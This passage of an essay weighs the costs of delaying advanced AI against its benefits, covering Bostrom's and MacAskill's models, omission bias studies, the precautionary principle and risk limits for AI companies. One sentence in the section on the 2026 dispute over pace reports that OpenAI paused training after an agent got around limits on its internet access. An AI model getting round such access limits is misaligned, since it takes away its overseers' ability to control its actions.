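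*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essays, finds their central argument surprisingly robust but objects that they speculate too much about how the future will go. The value of F is an obvious example, since a world without poverty or disease might score 5% or 80%, depending on how much better the best future would be. The essays tell readers to assume they have almost no idea what that best future looks like.

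The average in F can also hide futures that are worse than extinction. Suppose half of the futures in which we survive score 30% and the other half −10%. F is still 10%, but raising the bad half to 0% would gain 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 points, twice as much as making survival certain. MacAskill accepts that such futures could deserve the highest priority, though his essays mostly discuss how to make good futures better.

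### The 2026 dispute over pace

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, of old age and disease. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain. If they are right and research makes no progress, never launching can be the better choice even in Bostrom's model, because a 99% risk exceeds his limit of 97%.

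The dispute reached the leading AI companies in late summer 2026. In August OpenAI announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

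These positions are easier to compare if each is stated as the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would make a year's delay worthwhile. The table below gives these figures, calculated from the models for a starting risk of 4%.

| What the analyst counts | Reduction needed to justify one year's delay |
|---|---|
| All future lives for a billion years, without discounting | 0.0000001 percentage points |
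| 10% growth but no longer lives (γ = 2) | 0.1 points |
| 10% growth and half the death rate (γ = 2) | 0.6 points |
| People alive now, who could live 1,400 years, with 0.75% dying each year | 0.7 points |
| People alive now, who could live 1,400 years, with 2.5% dying each year | 2.4 points |

If two people agree that a year's pause would lower the risk from 4% to 3%, that reduction is enough to justify the pause in every row except the last. If they think it would lower the risk only to 3.8%, their decision depends on whether AI is likely to lengthen lives and whether to count people who don't exist yet.

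The same approach can test claims about OpenAI's two-week pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 2.4 million people die in two weeks. An opponent could blame the pause for those deaths only if it delayed a successful superintelligence by the full two weeks and that superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of them. If other companies kept working, the pause may have delayed superintelligence by much less, and it may also have done less for safety than its supporters hope.

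Both of OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own systems, so they resemble Bostrom's rule of waiting when tests go badly more than a fixed delay of a year. An industry-wide slowdown would need wider agreement, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended. Governments might build oppressive controls to enforce the pause, or never lift it. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, but a pause that raised the risk would fail the test in every row of the table.

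Under MacAskill's argument, the value of a pause also depends on how it changes F. With his figures, a year's delay that raised F from 10% to 10.5% would be worth as much as one that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 84%. A government could use the time to decide who will control powerful AI, for instance. But if it used the time to concentrate that control in its own hands, the delay could lower F even while making extinction less likely.

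### Assumptions that drive the answers apart

Deciding whose interests to count has by far the largest effect, changing the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay by a factor of several million. Whose interests to count is a moral question, so more data about AI can't settle it.

People alive today would also disagree about the best launch date. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and are less able to wait. If society gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, the best date moves earlier. If about 70 years counts as a full life, it moves later, because the young could lose years they were due and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people value extra years less in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's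 sake, though some young people might want an earlier launch to help their grandparents.

Another moral disagreement is over how bad extinction is. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and they would accept less risk than his tables allow.

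Research could settle other disagreements. The effect of delay on risk depends on how quickly safety work succeeds. Nobody knows that rate, so Bostrom's tables cover rates of progress from zero to 99% a year. If a company could show that six months of work had halved a measured danger, the case for another six months would be much stronger than if it had found no reduction.

The value of hurrying also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people alive could then expect to survive a 50-year wait, and it might make sense to launch superintelligence only after safety research had made the risk very small. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but successful research on ageing would let more people survive a long delay.

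## Does counting missed benefits make reckless decisions easier?

Under Bostrom's simplest calculation, a risk of up to 97% that everyone dies is acceptable. This raises the worry that counting missed benefits can excuse almost any danger. The worry is partly right, because people can exaggerate a missed benefit, and adding it to a total can hide who gets hurt. But most objections concern how to count missed benefits, and few are good reasons to leave them out.

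### Is causing harm worse than withholding a benefit?

In the screening example, deploying the software everywhere averts 210 deaths on average and causes 45. Subtracting the second figure from the first treats a death the service causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent, but many people think causing a death is worse.

Philosophers discuss this as the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see Jones as any better, and Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Warren Quinn objected that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue can be equally bad,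 even though killing takes much stronger reasons to justify. If he is right, the 45 deaths deserve extra weight, though the other 210 still belong in the table. A weight of about 1.6 was enough to make the pilot the better choice.

Some psychologists think the extra weight is often a mistake. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease, but its side effects kill some children. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still require the vaccine. The vaccine would save lives overall at any rate up to 9 in 10,000, but only 9% of the students went that high. Most gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths at all.

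Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to equal or smaller harm from acting. They argue that someone who must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from one population, should kill the five. Everyone in the population would want this choice, because each of them is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing.

In another of their experiments, 40 people considered a vaccine that killed 10 children in 100,000 and said how deadly the flu would have to be before they vaccinated their own child. The average answer was 2,584 deaths in 100,000. This average is weak evidence of an enormous bias, because a single answer of 100,000 would have raised it by 2,500.

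Other researchers doubted the whole finding. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, put similar choices to 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced. They argued that the earlier measures had made people look more reluctant than they were. People's choices depended more on which bad outcome they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that still showed the bias, though some people showed the opposite bias. They thought the bias would matter even if only a substantial minority had it.

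A later review, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they made decisions, and there were some signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* successfully repeated an earlier experiment on how people judge harmful acts and omissions, with 313 participants. The tendency is therefore probably real but moderate.

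### Does the bias explain the intuition?

The experiments can't show by themselves whether this common intuition is a mistake. One argument that it is comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on framing. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by how many people they would save, 72% preferred the one that would certainly save 200. When they were described by how many people would die, only 22% preferred the same programme, under which 400 would certainly die. Some philosophers suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm comes from this dislike of losses. If so, the distinction would depend on the baseline against which losses are measured.

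Frances Kamm answers with an example in which everybody stands to lose. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antidote, because venomous snakes will reach the town within hours. One healthy person is blocking the road, and you can arrive in time only by running them over. Any of the six who died would lose the life they now have, so a dislike of losses can't explain why it still seems wrong to kill the one.

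Ritov and Baron's own results suggest that many of the students objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived, and not just to acting. In one version, the children the vaccine killed were the same ones who would have died of the disease. The share of students who would accept the highest risk then rose from 9% to 47%, even though the government was still vaccinating everyone. Baron and Ritov later concluded that the bias was largely about causing harm directly, and much less about acting. Someone who thinks direct causation matters morally could accept all these results and deny that they show any bias.

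Omission bias therefore seems to explain only part of the moral intuition. The argument about random victims is more useful for policy because it shows when the intuition should count for less. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh similarly suggests that harm is not especially hard to justify when, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, the act raises nobody's risk. The 45 deaths need little or no extra weight if the scan-reading software lowers every woman's chance of dying, but the objection is much stronger if the software raises the risk for some women to lower it for others.

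The law often favors inaction, whatever the risks. Ritov and Baron point out that American manufacturers were liable for injuries from their vaccines but not for declining to make one. By 1987 only one American company still made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and it set aside 70% of the price for lawsuits. A company facing that liability has a good financial reason to withhold a product that would save lives, even if nobody there has omission bias.

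### Losses that nobody can recover from

A harder objection concerns ruin. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that no benefit can justify a risk of it. If each use of a technology carries a chance p of ruin, then after n uses

chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each use carries an independent one-in-10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm reaches 63% after 10,000 uses and 99% after about 46,000, even though each risk looks reasonable when considered alone.

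They also treat the loss as infinite because it is permanent. The expected loss is then infinite at any probability above zero, while the possible gains are finite, so comparing losses with gains makes no sense. Under their rule, anyone proposing an action that might cause systemic ruin must first show with near certainty that it is safe.

They apply the rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They leave out vaccines, and also small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident stays local. They include genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and are grown over huge areas. Scan-reading software would fall outside the rule, because even a fault in every hospital at once would end when the hospitals switched the software off. An AI system that could help someone make a pandemic virus, or that people could no longer control, might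 fall inside it.

The repetition argument holds when the risk of each use stays the same. If people learn from each use and the risk keeps falling, ruin need not be inevitable. For example, if the first use carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each use after that, the total risk stays below 2% however many times people use the technology. This supports limiting total risk over time rather than banning every risk.

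The infinity argument has a deeper problem, because refusing a technology can also end in ruin. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new technology carries a one-time 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity, but would remove another threat that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year. Over a century the second threat adds up to about 1 in 1,000, so refusing is ten times as dangerous. If both losses are infinite, the expected loss is infinite whichever choice people make, so they have to compare the probabilities. And if a loss is infinite because it lasts forever, then permanently giving up a large benefit is an infinite loss too.

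Taleb and colleagues treat most natural risks as practically zero because life has survived billions of years of natural variation. They also warn that a new technology brought in against one threat often creates others, and they would rather remove the cause of the threat. That is good advice when it is possible, but it helps less against an asteroid or a rival country that won't stop its own dangerous research.

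"The Precautionary Principle" is less convincing about ordinary suffering. It compares arguments that modified crops will prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. It adds that bad policy causes most hunger, and that governments can put vitamin A into food without Golden Rice. A safer alternative is a good reason to refuse a risky one. But the paper's principle would reject the crops even if there were no alternative, since no number of famine deaths short of ruin could outweigh a genuine risk of ruin. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether a danger counts as systemic, and many scientists would dispute that label for modified crops.

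Regulators can be much stricter about large losses without calling them infinite. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch limit for nuclear accidents in which the permitted yearly probability of 10 × N deaths is

10⁻⁵ ÷ N²

The Dutch formula limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to one in 100,000. The limit is one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000, so it falls a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in deaths. If extended to the deaths of eight billion people, the formula would allow a yearly probability of about 10⁻²³. Nobody could demonstrate a risk that low, so for extinction the formula gives much the same result as a ban, and has the same difficulty when every option carries some risk.

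### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general version of this complaint in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all". It requires regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But both regulating and leaving things alone create risks, so the principle forbids every option, including the ones it recommends. For example, a strict reading would have forbidden Germany from running its nuclear reactors and from burning the coal that replaced them.

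Sunstein doesn't object to every form of precaution. In an article for the Cato Institute, he contrasts the strong version of the precautionary principle with a weak one, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and doesn't make the people who create a risk prove that it is safe. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005), he prefers balancing costs against benefits for most decisions. He has also defended a narrower rule for catastrophes, the anti-catastrophe principle. Under this rule, when nobody can assign probabilities and one possible outcome is catastrophic, people should lean towards maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, while still considering what they would lose by choosing it.

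Taleb and colleagues object that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. They also reject the common complaint that precaution would stop people crossing the road, because a pedestrian's mistake kills one person and doesn't spread. They think progress has always come from small experiments whose failures stay small, so their version of precaution wouldn't forbid everything. The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both want special treatment for a small class of catastrophes. Sunstein's narrower rule works well when only one option could end in catastrophe, as when a laboratory proposes to create a new pathogen out of curiosity. If every option could end in extinction, the worst outcomes are equally bad, so the rule can't choose between them.

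A moral rule can produce the same paralysis. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost any action may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. One reply is that their actions are just as likely to lead to unforeseeable benefits. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that doing good lacks the special weight of doing harm and so can't cancel it, as Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Unruh's suggestion about foreseeable risk avoids the problem, because an ordinary trip to the shops doesn't predictably raise anyone's risk.

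The July 2026 Windows on Theory essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes one such conflict in AI policy, between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but also makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The writer, who has ties to OpenAI and Harvard but speaks for neither, wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. This approach would prevent many needless bans, but it would tend to neglect dangers that are hard to measure, such as mass persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its main safety framework in 2025.

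### Different people gain and lose

The total benefit can increase even when some people end up worse off. Suppose the software causes 20 deaths a year among women with dense breast tissue, in whom tumours are harder to see, but prevents 120 among other women. It would prevent 100 deaths a year overall, which looks like a success, although all the deaths it causes would be among women who don't benefit from it.

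Economists sometimes defend such totals by saying that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In practice the winners often don't pay, and no payment compensates someone who has died. Radiologists can see from a mammogram whether the tissue is dense, so a better remedy here is for the service to have them read scans of dense tissue without the software, which would avert all 120 deaths. An analyst who reported only the total of 100 would have missed this option.

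Ritov and Baron told participants that 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to fatal side effects, that no test could identify them, and that the overall risk was no higher than before. Twelve of the 24 people in the analysis became less willing to vaccinate, and two became more willing. Ritov and Baron considered this a second mistake, because information that nobody can get shouldn't change the decision. But an AI developer can often find out who is at risk by testing the system on different groups of patients, so reluctance is useful there if it leads someone to run the test.

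Consent can make an unequal risk easier to justify. A woman who distrusts the software could ask for a radiologist to read her scan, but she can't opt out of a pandemic that a stranger started with an AI model's help. For risks that people can't refuse, regulators can limit the risk to each person as well as the total. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit each person's chance of death to one in a million a year. American oil and gas facilities must also meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, and a large benefit to the rest of the country doesn't relax either rule.

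An analyst's definition of harm can also leave out some of the people who are harmed. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that a risk limit for AI might cover harm to users and harm by criminals but exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. That may be sensible for a public safety rule. But if a company used the same definition in a cost-benefit analysis and counted cheaper services as a benefit, it would include the gain from replacing workers without subtracting those workers' losses.

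A harm-only analysis also overlooks people who lose out, so none of this is a reason to prefer it. For example, it leaves out the women whose cancers the present service misses, who didn't agree to that risk either.

### Forecasts from people who gain by them

A vendor that predicts its software will avert 100 deaths a year earns money if the health service believes it. Forecasts for large construction projects have the same problem. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who has compared forecasts for many such projects with their results, found that planners tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Some are too optimistic, and others exaggerate because the most attractive forecast wins the funding.

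He recommends reference class forecasting, in which an analyst finds comparable finished projects, works out how their results compared with their planners' forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast by the same proportion. The analyst considers the details that make the new project look special only afterwards, if at all.

In the screening example, suppose earlier medical software that worked at all delivered, on average, half the benefit its makers promised. The forecast then falls from 100 deaths prevented a year to 50.

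| Choice | Expected deaths averted, vendor's forecast | Expected deaths averted, corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 165 | 60 |
| Pilot | 142.5 | 69 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The correction makes the pilot the best choice, although the software is still well worth having. In fact the case for skipping the pilot fails once the benefit is below about 64 deaths a year. (The average must leave out software that failed completely, because the 0.7 probability of success already allows for failure.)

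The method is weaker for a new technology, because people can argue about what it resembles. An enthusiast might compare advanced AI with electricity, and a sceptic might compare it with a series of overpromised computer systems. An analyst who tries several reference classes can at least show how much the answer depends on the choice.

Forecasts of harm have the same problem. An opponent may exaggerate the danger, while a company facing a fixed limit on risk has a reason to understate it. To make forecasts harder to distort, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the forecast of a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it, and asking separate assessors about each. A health service could do the same with benefits by asking one group how many extra cancers the software finds and another how many of the women with those cancers will live longer.

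Companies can also underestimate benefits that they can't sell. To decide how much benefit should justify a risk of death, shipping regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation that measured benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues warn that revenue may leave out many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. Inflated forecasts are therefore a reason to correct the benefit figures. If officials left the figures out, the vendor would still make the same promises in meetings, and nobody would have to check those promises.

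### Benefits with no upper limit

Some promised benefits are so large that they outweigh catastrophic risks even after their probability is heavily discounted. Suppose an advocate claims that launching a new AI system a year early has a one in a billion chance of adding 10³⁸ lives, the population Bostrom imagined. The expected gain is 10²⁹ lives, more than enough to outweigh the death of everyone now on Earth. If a critic cuts the probability by a factor of a million, the advocate can imagine a future with more people.

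An opponent can counter an enormous imagined benefit with an equally large imagined disaster, which is roughly what happens when someone treats ruin as infinite. The comparison then depends on what each side can imagine, and an analyst who allows unlimited values on only one side has decided the answer in advance.

A sensible analyst assigns lower probabilities to larger claimed benefits. If each tenfold increase in the benefit makes it a hundred times less likely, each larger benefit adds only a tenth as much to the average as the one before, and the total stays finite. The real probabilities may not fall that fast. But an advocate who says they don't should have to produce evidence for the larger claim, and usually has none beyond what supported the smaller one.

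Even if the benefit is that large, it may not justify hurrying. In the screening example, the case for skipping the pilot depended only on the benefit the pilot delayed. Bostrom concluded from his very large estimates of the benefit that safety matters far more than speed.

Speculative benefits can still go in the table, with their assumed mechanism and a signpost that would show whether they are becoming more likely, but they should stay out of the total until someone has evidence for them. Speculative harms need the same treatment unless they would be irreversible, because conclusive evidence of an irreversible harm may arrive only when it is too late to act. The same exception applies to an irreversible loss of benefit, such as the extinction of a plant that might have supplied a medicine.

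### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to put harms and missed benefits in separate columns. Someone who thinks that a death caused is worse than a death allowed can then apply a weight, and someone who disagrees can leave it out. Separate columns also make double counting easier to spot. The AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, partly does this. According to Koessler and colleagues, its definition of risk covers both good and bad effects, which ensures that both are mentioned, but an analyst could still combine them into one score.

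Both columns also need the same standard of evidence, baseline, time period and treatment of uncertainty. An AI company that requires test results before it records a danger should also require them before it records a benefit such as a cure. A government can hold both estimates to the same standards and still demand a larger margin of safety for harm that it can't reverse. The frontier AI companies' safety frameworks fall short of equal standards, since they have tests and thresholds for dangers but none for benefits.

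A third column should name the people who gain and lose. "Society" is too vague to show that one group of patients takes the risk for another. Where possible, the people named should see the estimates before the decision, since they are the most likely to notice that something is missing. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their risk limits, and AI regulators could do the same.

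The last safeguard is to set limits on harm before counting the benefits of a particular project. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable after they have found it, and that setting a limit in advance makes this harder. Benefits should still inform the limit. Society tolerates some deaths from aviation because flying is useful, and a limit that ignored this would ground every aircraft. But once the limit is set, the benefits of one especially attractive aircraft shouldn't change it.

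Some industries set two limits on risk. No benefit or saving justifies a risk above the higher limit. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This lets operators weigh costs and benefits, but only below the higher limit.

AI policy has adopted this safeguard more than the others, at least on paper. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Under NIST's framework, companies are supposed to define how much risk they will tolerate, but they get little guidance on how. The EU's AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no number. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems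 until December 2027 at the earliest.

A company can also rewrite a limit it set for itself, and reviewers thought several leading AI companies had already weakened their promises to pause near danger thresholds. Limits sometimes need to change as evidence improves or a benefit becomes more certain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, because a company collects the profit from a risky model while other people bear much of the harm. Until regulators do, a company could at least agree not to change a limit while it has a model waiting for release.
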